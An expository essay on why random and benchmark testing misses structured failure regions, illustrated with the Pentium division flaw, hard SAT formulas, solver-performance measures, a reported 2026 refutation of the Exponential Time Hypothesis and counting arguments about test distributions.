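# Why Random and Benchmark Tests Miss Structured Failures in Capable AI Systems

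## Failure regions and the inputs that tests draw

Engineers and researchers usually judge a computer system by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the errors. The count predicts fairly well how the system will do on a similar mix of inputs. It is much less reliable for detecting structured failures, in which the system nearly always fails on a small group of inputs that share a pattern, because the sample may contain few or none of those inputs. Researchers have found structured failures in arithmetic circuits, programs that solve logic formulas, game-playing programs and language models.

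### Terms

An *instance* is a single input to a problem, such as a pair of numbers to divide, a formula, an exam question or a chess position. The *test distribution*, P, is the rule by which testers choose instances, whether or not they wrote it down. Examples include drawing both numbers at random from all those the chip can represent and using the 500 questions a committee collected. The *deployment distribution*, Q, is how often each instance occurs in actual use. People seldom know Q precisely, it differs between users, and it need not resemble P.

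A *failure region*, F, is a set of instances that share a describable property and on which the system fails much more often than elsewhere. The property has to be something one could check without running the system. Otherwise "the inputs it got wrong" would count as a region, and every system that ever made an error would have one. The *failure mass* of F under P is the probability that a single draw from P lands in F:

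P(F) = the sum of P(x) over all instances x in F

Q(F) is the same sum with Q in place of P. A test drawn from P is most misleading when P(F) is tiny and Q(F) is not. A small Q(F) can also matter if a single failure does serious harm or if someone has a reason to look for inputs in F.

Other kinds of failure can produce the same test score as a failure region. A system may be inconsistent on a single instance, right on one run and wrong on the next. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a silicon-level study of processor faults, reports that some of Intel's 386 chips multiplied numbers incorrectly and unpredictably, depending on temperature, voltage and clock frequency. Repeating the calculation exposes such a fault, but not a failure region, where the same input fails every time or nearly every time. A system may also be weak in general, like a slide rule, which gives about three correct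 digits whatever numbers are multiplied.

Suppose three systems each score 99 percent on a large test. The first fails about once in a hundred tries on any instance. The second fails on 1 percent of the instances, scattered with no pattern that anyone can find. The third always fails on a 1 percent that look alike and never fails elsewhere. Only for the third could someone say in advance which inputs to avoid. There are also mixed cases. A language model that picks its words partly at random may fail nine times in ten on the instances in a region, rather than every time.

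*Structure* means regularity in an instance beyond its size, such as symmetry, repetition or the pattern of links between its parts. The same structure can make an instance easier for one algorithm and harder for another, so structure is not the same as difficulty. For example, on a list of 10,000 numbers that is already in order, insertion sort, a textbook method that moves each number back to its proper place, needs only 9,999 comparisons. Quicksort in its simplest form, which splits the list around its first element and then sorts the two parts, makes 49,995,000 comparisons on the same list, against roughly 156,000 on a typical shuffled one.

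### The Pentium division flaw

In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a number theorist at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) on several computers. A machine with Intel's new Pentium processor gave a different total from one with an older Intel 486. In *Pentium FDIV flaw*, Nicely (2011) describes ruling out the compiler and the circuit board and tracing the difference to a single division, 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. Intel had found the same fault in its own testing a few months before, when the chip had already been on sale for about a year.

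The Pentium divides by a fast form of long division in base 4. At each step the circuit holds a partial remainder p and the divisor d, which it scales to lie between 1 and 2. It picks a quotient digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, subtracts q times d, and multiplies the rest by 4:

next p = 4(p − qd)

The method works only while p stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. To pick q quickly, the circuit looks it up in a table of 2,048 cells, indexed by seven bits of p and four bits of d. Five cells that should have held 2 held 0. When a division reads one of these cells, p is just under 8d/3 and the circuit subtracts nothing instead of 2d, so the next remainder is almost four times the limit. For certain values of p, either of two digits works, but Edelman (1997) points out in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that after an invalid digit the circuit never gets back to the right quotient.

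Intel said a script dropped the entries while copying the table into the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* disputes this, using a microscope examination of the transistors that store the table. It finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that fits a wrongly chosen boundary line rather than a copying error.

Five bad cells in 2,048 sounds like a fault that any test would find. The division runs for 34 steps, and if each step landed on a cell at random, about one division in twelve would go wrong. The steps do not land at random. Edelman proves that a division can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and can enter that one, on the way to an error, only from two particular places lower in the table. The conditions on the divisor are correspondingly narrow. Coe and Tang (1995), in *It takes six ones to reach a flaw*, proved that bits 5 to 10 after the binary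 point must all be ones, and Edelman gives a second proof. The four bits in front of them must also match one of the bad columns of the table, so the scaled divisor has to begin in one of five ways:

- 1.0001 111111
- 1.0100 111111
- 1.0111 111111
- 1.1010 111111
- 1.1101 111111

In decimal, the divisors most at risk are just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or just below one of these multiplied by a power of two. For instance, the binary number 1.0111111… is just under 1.5, which is half of 3. Nicely's prime is 18,391 less than 3 × 2^38. Tim Coe, an engineer who worked out the chip's division method from its wrong answers, found a worse case, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, whose divisor is 3 × 2^20 − 1. The correct quotient is 1.33382045 to eight decimal places, but the flawed chip returns 1.33373907.

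The bit pattern is necessary for an error but far from sufficient. About one random divisor in 205 begins with one of the five patterns, and with such a divisor only about one random dividend in 43 million produces an error. A useful choice of F is therefore the set of operand pairs whose division reaches an empty cell. Anyone can check whether a pair is in F without a Pentium, by working through the division on paper or in a simulation.

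### Twenty-seven thousand years or twenty-four days

Intel published Sharangpani and Barton's white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*, on 30 November 1994. The paper's test distribution treated every bit pattern as equally likely in both operands. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, published that December in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, gives the resulting failure mass as 1.14 × 10^−10, or one division in 8.77 billion. Intel rounded this to one in nine billion, assumed that a spreadsheet user performs 1,000 divisions a day, and calculated one error every nine million days. Intel reported this as 27,000 years, although nine million days is a little under 25,000 years.

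On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and IBM Research (1994) published an estimate of one error every 24 days. This differed from Intel's estimate because the two companies made different assumptions about which numbers people divide and how many divisions they do.

IBM based its choice of numbers on simulated money calculations. It added and subtracted ten random amounts, such as $3.47, and examined the bits of the result. In 188 of 100,000 trials, the result had one of the five dangerous beginnings and a run of 32 ones, which random bits would produce about once in 13.7 billion trials. The cause is ordinary rounding. Decimal fractions like 4.1 and 1.1 have no exact binary form, so a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 gets a number slightly below 3, displays it as 3.0, and may then divide by it. IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 is at risk, and that one dividend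 in 100,000 produces an error with such a divisor. That gives one error in 100 million divisions, about 90 times Intel's estimate.

IBM assumed 15 minutes of continuous recalculation a day at about 4,700 divisions a second. That makes 4.2 million divisions a day, or 4,200 times Intel's figure, so 100 million divisions would take about 24 days.

So the larger part of the disagreement did not concern bit patterns, and it is also the weakest part of IBM's case. Gwennap objected that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions each time it recalculates. Because the flaw is deterministic, a division that came out right once will always come out right, so repeating it adds no new chance of an error. The factor of 90 has a better foundation, though Gwennap regarded it as an extreme upper bound because IBM had left out whole numbers, the most common operands. Small whole numbers are safe divisors,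 since the smallest with the dangerous bit pattern is 1,151.

*Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005; first published in 1995) independently supports the view that the choice of operands matters a great deal. Pratt ran a program that started with only the number 1 and applied random arithmetic to its own results. Of its 50 million divisions, 12 were wrong. He also tried what he called "bruised" integers, which are whole numbers up to 100 minus one millionth. Dividing 4.999999 by 14.999999 should give 0.33333329, but the Pentium gave 0.333329.

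| Operands | Divisions per error | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, single precision | 40 billion | Pratt |
| Random pairs, higher precision | 9 billion | Intel's white paper |
| Results of sums in dollars and cents | 100 million | IBM Research |
| Results of random arithmetic starting from 1 | 4 million | Pratt |
| Divisors such as 2.9999995 | 200,000 | Coe, reported by Gwennap |
| "Bruised" whole numbers up to 100 | 400, counting only relative errors of a millionth or more | Pratt |

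The chip and its five empty cells are the same in every row. The error rate varies by a factor of about 100 million only because the input distribution changes.

Q(F) for the typical owner is harder to estimate. Nicely mostly sided with Intel, noting that roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year and nobody else had noticed anything. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a wrong quotient came with no warning and usually differed only in its later digits. Better evidence comes from a reward that Nicely's workplace offered to anyone who could show an error from the flaw on two public machines with the faulty chip, without using code contrived for the purpose. No one collected it in five years. For Nicely's own research, however, Q(F) was large enough to spoil the results within months.

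Large test suites did no better than ordinary users. The makers of the mathematics program Mathematica reported, in *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug*, that the huge set of tests they run on every version had not turned up one natural occurrence of the bug. Pratt argued that engineers writing tests by hand will skip table entries they believe are unreachable, and that testing the other entries carefully does not make up for this. He thought random inputs had a better chance of catching such errors, because the engineers' beliefs do not affect which inputs are drawn. William Kahan, a specialist in computer arithmetic, wrote a tester that improves on purely random sampling by choosing operands close to the boundaries in the table, where Edelman says errors are most likely. In December 1994 Intel agreed to replace the chips for everyone, and the following month it announced a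 $475 million charge.

### Logic formulas and benchmarks

The Pentium's failure region came from a mistake in a table, and correcting the table removed it. Programs that solve logic formulas have failure regions even when their code is correct.

The problem they solve is *SAT*, short for satisfiability. A formula contains *variables*, each of which can be true or false. A *clause* is a list of variables, some perhaps with "not" in front, joined by "or", and the formula joins its clauses by "and". Here is one with three variables:

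(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

The formula is *satisfiable* if some choice of true and false for its variables makes every clause true. Setting x and z to true and y to false does this. Suppose the formula also had two more clauses, (not x or y) and (x or z). If x is true, the second and fourth clauses force z and y to be true. If x is false, the first and fifth clauses force y and z to be true. The third clause is false when y and z are both true, so the longer formula is unsatisfiable.

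A *SAT solver* is a program that takes such a formula and either finds a satisfying assignment or shows that none exists. Three variables allow eight assignments, few enough to check by hand. Each further variable doubles the number, and 300 variables allow about 2 × 10^90. A correct solver never gives a wrong answer, so it fails only by running out of time or memory. The size of a formula does not by itself determine how hard it is to solve. In *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, Nordström (2015) described solvers that handled industrial formulas with millions of variables, often in time roughly proportional to the formula's length, while even the best solvers failed on specially built formulas with a few hundred variables.

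Researchers compare solvers and most other systems on *benchmarks*, which are fixed collections of instances with an agreed scoring method. For solvers, the instances are formulas, and a common score is the number solved within a time limit. For a language model, they may be exam questions, and the usual score is *accuracy*, the share of questions it answers correctly. A benchmark scored this way is a test distribution that gives each of its n instances a weight of 1/n and every other instance zero.

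A failure region can have little effect on a benchmark score even when it causes many errors in use. Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions fall in F. A model that gets all 5 wrong and 985 of the other 995 right scores 98.5 percent. A second model that answers the questions in F correctly but is otherwise identical scores 99.0 percent. If one in five customer questions falls in F and the rest resemble the benchmark's other questions, the first model will be right about 79 percent of the time and the second about 99 percent.

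## Why formula size does not predict how long a SAT solver takes

Practical SAT solvers skip nearly all of the 2^n possible assignments to a formula's n variables. How many they skip depends mostly on how the clauses fit together.

### How a CDCL solver works

The main kind of SAT solver uses *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. Vanhove (2024), in *SAT solving using conflict-driven clause learning*, divides the method into unit propagation, conflict analysis with clause learning, and a form of backtracking that can skip several guesses at once. The small unsatisfiable formula given earlier is enough to show most of this:

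1. x or y
2. not x or z
3. not y or not z
4. not x or y
5. x or z

Suppose the solver first guesses that x is true. Clause 2 can then hold only if z is true, and clause 4 only if y is true, so the solver sets both to true. This step is called *unit propagation*. When all but one of the *literals* (variables or their negations) in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. With these values, clause 3 is false, which is called a *conflict*.

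A plain backtracking program would undo the guess and try x false. A CDCL solver first traces the cause of the conflict. It starts with the false clause, clause 3 (not y or not z), and finds that clause 4 forced y. Together, these two clauses imply (not x or not z). Clause 2 forced z, and combining it with the new clause leaves (not x). The solver stores (not x) as a *learnt clause* and withdraws the guess.

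Unit propagation now makes x false, clause 1 makes y true, clause 5 makes z true, and clause 3 fails again. No guess is left to withdraw, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

With three variables, learning saves no work. But suppose these five clauses were part of a formula with 100 other variables, and the solver had guessed values for 20 of those before it got to x. The learnt clause (not x) contains none of the 20, so the solver can drop all of those guesses at once, set x to false, and finish. A plain backtracking program that always guessed the 20 first would run into the same contradiction for each combination of their values, about a million times.

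Most solvers also *restart* from time to time, dropping their guesses but keeping the learnt clauses. Design choices like this can change solving time considerably. In *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) ran one solver with three restart rules on 2,145 formulas from a single source. The solver averaged 18.1 seconds without restarts, 8.6 on a standard schedule, and 6.1 when it restarted after every conflict. The researchers do not expect the same ranking on formulas from other sources.

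Every combining step in the conflict analysis uses one rule, *resolution*:

from (C or v) and (D or not v), derive (C or D)

Here v is a variable, and C and D stand for whatever else the two clauses contain. The rule is valid because C must hold if v is false, and D must hold if v is true. A *refutation* is a series of such steps that ends in the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The run above contains one. Clauses 3, 4 and 2 gave (not x). Clauses 3 and 5 give (x or not y), which clause 1 reduces to x. Combining x and (not x) gives the empty clause. This refutation has a *length* of ten clauses, including the five original ones.

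Any CDCL run on an unsatisfiable formula yields a refutation in this way, and since the solver carries out the steps itself, the refutation cannot be longer than the run. Nordström concludes that if every refutation of a formula is long, every CDCL run on it is long too, however well the solver guesses. The argument does not cover preprocessing, in which a solver rewrites the formula before the search starts. Mikša and Nordström write in *Long Proofs of (Seemingly) Simple Formulas* that it also fails for solvers that reason about counts or systems of linear equations, or that introduce new variables.

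Plain backtracking corresponds to a weaker system, *tree-like* resolution, in which a proof must derive a clause again each time it uses it. *Ordering formulas* encode the false statement that some finite ordered set has no smallest element. In *An Exponential Separation Between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers*, Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh proved that one version of CDCL solves these formulas in *polynomial* time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of variables, but tree-like refutations of them grow exponentially. Specialists have sometimes mistaken such formulas for truly hard ones. According to Nordström, Krishnamurthy conjectured in 1985 that ordering formulas were hard for resolution in general, but in 1996 Stålmarck found refutations about as long as the formulas themselves.

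### Pigeons, holes and counting

The best-known formula that really is hard for resolution encodes the statement that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. The variable p(i, j) is true when pigeon i sits in hole j, and there are two kinds of clause:

- for each pigeon i: p(i, 1) or p(i, 2) or … or p(i, n)
- for each hole j and each pair of pigeons i and k: not p(i, j) or not p(k, j)

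With ten holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses. Counting the pigeons and holes shows that it is unsatisfiable, but Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with n. Nordström, who writes that resolution "really cannot count", summarises later work by Raz and Razborov showing that the formula stays hard however many pigeons there are.

A clause can state only that at least one of its literals is true. Stating that at least 10 of 20 variables are true therefore takes 167,960 clauses, one for every group of 11, if the clauses use only those 20 variables. Resolution has a similar problem with the pigeons. Once ten pigeons have gone into 20 holes, a person needs to remember only that ten holes are full, but the obvious resolution refutation has to deal separately with each of the 184,756 sets of ten holes they might fill. This explains only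 why the obvious refutation is long, but Haken proved that every other resolution refutation also grows exponentially.

Many later proofs of this kind work through *width*, the number of literals in the longest clause of a refutation. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson proved in 2001 that for formulas whose own clauses are short,

length ≥ exp(c × w² / N)

where N is the size of the formula, w is the smallest width that any refutation can have, and c is a positive constant. If every refutation has to contain a clause whose length is a fixed fraction of N, then every refutation is exponentially long. It is usually easier to show that one long clause is unavoidable than to reason about whole refutations.

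A method that works with inequalities can easily prove the pigeonhole formula unsatisfiable. Each pigeon needs at least one hole, so adding over the pigeons gives at least n + 1 assignments. Each hole takes at most one pigeon, so adding over the holes gives at most n, which is a contradiction. Unlike the clauses, the inequalities exploit the formula's symmetry, in which any two pigeons are interchangeable and so are any two holes.

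### Small formulas that defeated solvers

The organisers of the 2002 SAT competition gave an award for the smallest formula, measured by number of literals, that no solver managed. The unsatisfiable winner was xor-chain/x1_36, submitted by Lintao Zhang and Sharad Malik, which has 106 variables and 844 literals in total. Le Berre (2002) reports in *Benchmarks* that the five best solvers each ran on it for up to six hours. The smallest unsolved satisfiable formula had 500 variables. Some other unsolved formulas had fewer variables but more literals. Solvers have improved greatly since 2002, and a failure in a competition does not show that a formula is hard for every method. Later solvers that include Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, can solve some families of formulas built from exclusive-or constraints, such as Tseitin formulas, in under a second.

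Ivor Spence designed a family of formulas that he and Allen Van Gelder extended in 2010 using combinatorial block designs. This family gives firmer evidence because it comes with a proof. The construction starts from an n-by-n grid. Four cells in every row and every column hold a variable, and one additional cell holds another, for a total of 4n + 1 variables. The clauses require at least two of the four variables in each row to be true and at least two of the four in each column to be false. In the row and the column that have five variables, they require at least three.

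The rows therefore need at least 2(n − 1) + 3 = 2n + 1 true variables, and the columns need at least 2n + 1 false ones. Together that is at least 4n + 2 variables, one more than the formula has. Van Gelder and Spence issued a 105-variable example (n = 26) as a challenge to solve within 24 hours. The encoding above produces only 220 clauses for it, each with three literals.

Mikša and Nordström proved that these formulas need exponentially long resolution refutations when the grid is an *expander*, meaning roughly that the variables in any moderately large set of rows are spread over many columns. Random grids almost always have this property. The proof relies on a pigeonhole formula contained in the larger one. To obtain it, they choose one variable in each row so that no two share a column, set these and the extra variable to true, and set the other variables in the five-variable column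 to false. Each of the n rows now needs one more true variable from at most three candidates, and each of the remaining n − 1 columns has room for only one. This is a pigeonhole formula with rows as pigeons and columns as holes. Fixing variables cannot make a formula harder to refute, so the original is at least as hard as this one.

They also ran three leading solvers of the time on the formulas, with a one-hour limit. The solvers ran out of time at around 100 to 120 variables, well below the size at which they did on random formulas. Sat4j, a solver that can recognise constraints of the form "at least two of these four", solved the 105-variable challenge in less than a second.

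The slowest formulas in these experiments came from very regular grids, in which each row repeats the row above shifted one cell to the right. This was surprising because such formulas provably have refutations of polynomial length. When Mikša and Nordström forced a solver to guess the variables row by row, it did far better on these formulas, though the same order worked poorly on random grids. So a solver can be slow even when a short proof exists, because its rules for choosing guesses do not lead it to that proof. Theorems about resolution do not cover this kind of failure. The finding also qualifies theoretical results from 2011, which researchers usually take to mean that CDCL has essentially the full power of resolution.

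### Random formulas, easy and hard

In 1979 Allen Goldberg found that a backtracking procedure took polynomial time on average on randomly generated formulas, which for some years made it possible to believe that hard formulas were rare. But his distribution can produce very easy formulas. Each variable independently appears in each clause plain, negated, or not at all. If those three cases are equally likely and there are 50 variables, a typical clause has about 33 literals, and any given assignment makes a random clause false with probability (2/3)^50, or about 1.6 in a billion. Even with 1,000 clauses, that assignment will almost certainly satisfy the formula.

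In 1983, John Franco and Marvin Paull showed that a small number of random guesses was enough to solve formulas from Goldberg's distribution, so the earlier result reflected the formulas more than the procedure. They also found that a version of the same procedure nearly always takes exponential time on formulas in which every clause has the same small number of literals.

In random *3-SAT*, the standard form of this model, a generator picks three different variables for each clause and negates each with probability one half. The quantity that matters is the *clause density*, the number of clauses m divided by the number of variables n. A given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is

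2^n × (7/8)^m

This shrinks towards zero as n grows if m/n is above ln 2 / ln(8/7), which is about 5.19. Above that density, almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. The change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable happens at a lower density, near 4.27.

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor reported in 1991 that the hardest random instances of several problems lie close to such a threshold. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) measured the effect for 3-SAT with a backtracking procedure. Its running time peaked near 4.3 clauses per variable, where about half of the formulas were satisfiable. When a formula has few clauses, almost any sequence of guesses leads to a solution, and when it has many, contradictions turn up after a few guesses. Near the threshold, the solver has to search deeply before a wrong guess produces a contradiction. Dense formulas are easy only by comparison, since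 Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random unsatisfiable formulas at a fixed high density need exponentially long resolution refutations.

Within 13 years, SAT went from looking easy to looking hard, mostly because researchers changed how they generated the formulas. Density is also not a useful guide to difficulty outside the random model. The block-design formula, with 105 variables and 220 clauses, has a density of about 2.1 clauses per variable. A random 3-SAT formula that sparse almost always has a satisfying assignment, and simple methods find one quickly. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical SAT Formulas*, note that one can generate both easy and hard formulas at the same density, and that the threshold is not well defined for industrial formulas.

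### What predicts running time

Researchers have proposed several other measures of structure to explain why solvers do so well on industrial formulas. Some concern the search directly.

A *strong backdoor* is a set of variables such that, whatever their values, unit propagation alone settles the rest of the formula. In the five-clause example, x is a strong backdoor on its own. A *weak backdoor* is a set of variables with at least one assignment from which unit propagation reaches a solution. Zulkoski and colleagues added the *LSR-backdoor*, a set of variables such that a CDCL solver with restarts can settle the formula while guessing values only for those variables. The *backbone* is the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. Backbones and weak backdoors are normally defined only for satisfiable formulas.

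The other measures use a graph with one point per variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. *Treewidth* says how far the graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, while k points with an edge between every pair have treewidth k − 1. *Community structure* is a division of the graph into groups with many edges inside them and few between them. Its quality is the *modularity*, Q:

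Q = the sum over all groups of [ e/E − (d/2E)² ]

E is the number of edges in the graph, e the number inside the group, and d the number of edge ends at the group's points. The squared term is about the share of edges that would fall inside the group in a random graph with the same number of edges at each point. Two triangles joined by a single edge have Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Q can approach 1. In the study by Zulkoski and colleagues, it averaged 0.75 for industrial formulas and 0.14 for random ones.

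That study covered 7,085 formulas and fitted statistical models to the logarithm of one solver's running time. The table gives each model's *adjusted R²*, roughly the share of the variation in running time that it accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit. The "application" formulas came from many industrial and other practical sources. People built the "crafted" formulas, mostly from mathematical puzzles and principles. The "Agile" formulas all came from SAGE, a tool that generates test inputs for software.

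| Measures in the model | Application | Crafted | Agile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables, clauses and density only | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Size and communities | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Size and treewidth | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Size and weak backdoors | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Size and LSR-backdoors | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Size and backbone | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Best combination of five measures | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

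In the top row, size and density account for 3 percent of the variation in running time across mixed industrial formulas and 84 percent across the Agile formulas. So size can predict running time very well among formulas that one program produced in one way, but it stops working when the collection mixes sources.

The lower rows need more caution. Many of the measures take so long to compute that Zulkoski and colleagues got no value for a large share of the formulas, even with 24 hours allowed for some of them. The backbone figure for application formulas, for example, rests on 218 of 1,238 formulas. Because each row uses a different subset, they warn against comparing the rows directly. For treewidth and backdoors, they had only upper bounds or approximate values. Still, for the application formulas, even the best model leaves 71 percent of the variation unexplained.

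Li and colleagues obtained much higher figures with *hierarchical community structure*. They split the graph into groups to maximize modularity, then kept splitting each group the same way until no further split helped. The result is a tree of groups, from which they computed 49 measures, such as the size of the smallest groups and the number of edges between groups at the top level. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicted the logarithm of running time with an R² of 0.83. Separate models scored 0.94 on Agile formulas, 0.85 on crafted, 0.81 on random, 0.74 on hardware and software verification, and 0.48 on cryptography.

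Part of the gain over the earlier study may have come from the choice of formulas. Li and colleagues began with 10,869 formulas and fitted the model to 1,880, after removing those that hit the 5,000-second limit and those that the solver finished almost instantly. A user would most want a predictor to separate these two extremes. They also used a more flexible model, and included density and other older measures alongside the new ones. The figure of 0.83 is therefore good evidence that structure and running time are correlated, but weaker evidence that the hierarchy is the reason.

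They also generated formulas with chosen structures. Raising the size of the smallest groups from 15 variables to 20 increased the solving time from 5 seconds to more than 5,000. Adding a fifth level to a four-level hierarchy increased it from 0.03 seconds to more than 5,000. Both changes also make the formula larger, so the experiments do not completely isolate the effect of structure, but a simple effect of size would not produce such large increases.

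Vardi, in *Boolean Satisfiability*, doubts that anyone can draw clear conclusions from a large mixed collection of formulas, and recommends using families of closely related formulas of increasing size, such as the pigeonhole formulas for n = 5, 6, 7. Plotting running time against size shows how running time grows within a family. The curve applies only to that family, though, and a user with a new formula may not know which family it resembles.

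Most of the single measures also have definite counterexamples. Mull and colleagues constructed highly modular formulas that need exponentially long refutations. According to Li and colleagues, the method hides a hard random formula inside one community or among the links between communities. Modularity is a total over the whole graph, so a small hard core barely changes it, much as five difficult questions barely change a benchmark score. Limiting the size and number of communities at every level rules out the most obvious places to hide a hard formula, but Li and colleagues proved that formulas with good hierarchical structure can still need refutations longer than polynomial.

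CDCL solvers handle many formulas with large treewidth, which Vardi observes is typical of real formulas. Some algorithms are fast whenever treewidth is small, but they are not CDCL solvers. A small backdoor guarantees that a short search exists, provided the solver guesses on the right variables. No solver can identify those variables at the start, and the regular grids of Mikša and Nordström show how much a bad order can slow the search.

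Running time depends on whether a short proof or an easily reached solution exists, and on whether the solver's guessing rules lead to it. None of these measures captures both. An industrial formula may also be easy for reasons that don't apply to a similar one, in which case no single number will explain solver success in general.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

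Until October 2026, most theorists also believed a general statement about size, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on its worst formulas with n variables. Under a stronger version, SETH, the best possible running time for *k-SAT*, where clauses have up to k literals, approaches 2^n as k increases.

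Both are false. On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that one of its models had found, along with a computer-checked proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the running time for n variables and m clauses as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than cn for every positive c, which is enough to refute ETH. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of that refutation on 16 October without human input. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof in November.

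Many theorems have the form "if ETH is true, this problem has no fast algorithm". For example, if ETH is true, no method for finding k points in a network that are all linked to each other can do much better than checking every group of k. These conditional theorems are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that the problems may still be hard, and that the new algorithm brings no improvement for others, such as the travelling salesman problem.

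OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing for anyone running a solver. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the algorithm's parameters to calculate when it starts doing anything other than trying every assignment. For the version that achieves the stated bound, this happens only once the number of variables and clauses reaches 2^131071, which has more than 39,000 digits. On any input that a computer could hold, the algorithm is an exhaustive search. The calculation does not apply to the other two constructions.

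The formula for the running time suggests that the new bound is an improvement only for extremely large numbers of variables. If logarithms are to base 2 and the hidden constant in the exponent is 1, which is a generous assumption, then log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97 for a million variables, so the exponent is 0.97n. A 2018 algorithm by Hertli, which Vardi lists, has a worst-case bound of about 1.307^n for 3-SAT, or 2^(0.386n). Under the same assumption, the new bound becomes better than Hertli's only at around 2^560 variables.

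The theorems about resolution do not depend on ETH. Haken, Chvátal and Szemerédi, and Mikša and Nordström proved results about the length of resolution proofs without assuming anything about what other algorithms can do. A block-design formula on a good expander needs a resolution refutation of length at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c, and OpenAI's algorithm takes fewer steps than that when n is large enough. On formulas that large, it must therefore beat every solver limited to resolution, using some form of reasoning that resolution can imitate only with exponentially long proofs. The challenge formula has only 105 variables, and at that size Sat4j's ability to count helps far more than OpenAI's algorithm would.

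## Why no fixed test distribution exposes every weak algorithm

How fast a solver looks depends on the formulas it receives. A tester might therefore hope to find one distribution that catches any bad solver, or any bad algorithm of another kind.

### Counting the simple inputs

The obvious candidate is the uniform distribution, which makes every string of n bits equally likely. It almost always produces strings with no regularity, and a counting argument shows how rare the exceptions are. Let the *description length* of a string be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. (Changing the programming language changes this by at most a fixed number of bits.) There are at most 2^j programs of exactly j bits, so the number of programs shorter than k bits is at most

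1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1

Fewer than 2^k programs are shorter than k bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^k strings have a description shorter than k bits. A string drawn uniformly from the 2^n strings of n bits therefore has such a short description with probability below 2^(k−n).

For n = 100 and k = 40, the probability is below 2^−60, or about one in 1.15 × 10^18. A tester drawing a billion strings a second would wait more than 36 years on average for the first one.

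So if a system fails only on strings with descriptions this short, uniform tests will practically never reveal it. The counting argument does not show that failures are of this kind. Large random 3-SAT formulas near 4.27 clauses per variable are hard for solvers, yet hardly any of them has a short description, and uniform sampling finds them at once. The argument also applies only when each string in a region has its own short description, not when the region as a whole does. For example, "strings that begin with 0" is a short description that covers half of all strings.

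The converse is partly true. Suppose a short program can list all the members of a failure region that contains 2^40 of the 2^100 strings. Then that program plus a 40-bit position in the list describes any member, so every member is fairly simple. This may mean very little for small inputs. The Pentium's failing operand pairs make up about one in 2^33 of all pairs, so giving a position in the list saves about 33 bits, but a program that simulates the division is far longer than 33 bits.

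Changing the test distribution changes which failures the tests are likely to miss, but some always remain. The 100-bit strings can be divided into 2^60 groups according to their first 60 bits. Whatever distribution the tester chooses, the probabilities of the groups add up to 1, so at least one group has a probability of 2^−60 or less. An algorithm that always fails on that group and is perfect elsewhere has less than one chance in a billion of failing even once in a billion tests. However, we constructed this algorithm after the tester chose the distribution, so the argument gives no reason to think that an algorithm somebody actually wrote would fail on that particular group.

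### A distribution that favours simple inputs

If uniform sampling misses simple inputs, a tester could give them more weight. The *universal distribution* gives a string x a weight of 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The programs are written in a language where each one marks its own end, which keeps the total weight at or below 1. Up to a constant factor, the weight of x is the probability that a computer prints x when its program is generated by coin tosses. Uniform sampling of 1,000-bit strings produces all zeros with a probability of about 10^−301. The universal weight of that string is roughly one in 100,000, up to a constant factor, because a program that prints it needs to specify little more than the number 1,000.

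Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that under the universal distribution, any algorithm that always halts has an average running time on inputs of length n of the same order as its longest running time at that length. Simple quicksort, which is slow on lists that are already in order, takes time proportional to n log n on average under the uniform distribution but to n² under the universal one.

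The proof uses a program that finds the slowest input of each length by running the algorithm on every input of that length and keeping the first of the slowest. The slowest input therefore has a short description once its length is known, so the universal distribution gives it at least 1/c of the total probability at that length, where c does not depend on the length. If the slowest input of length n takes time T(n), the average time for that length is at least T(n)/c and at most T(n).

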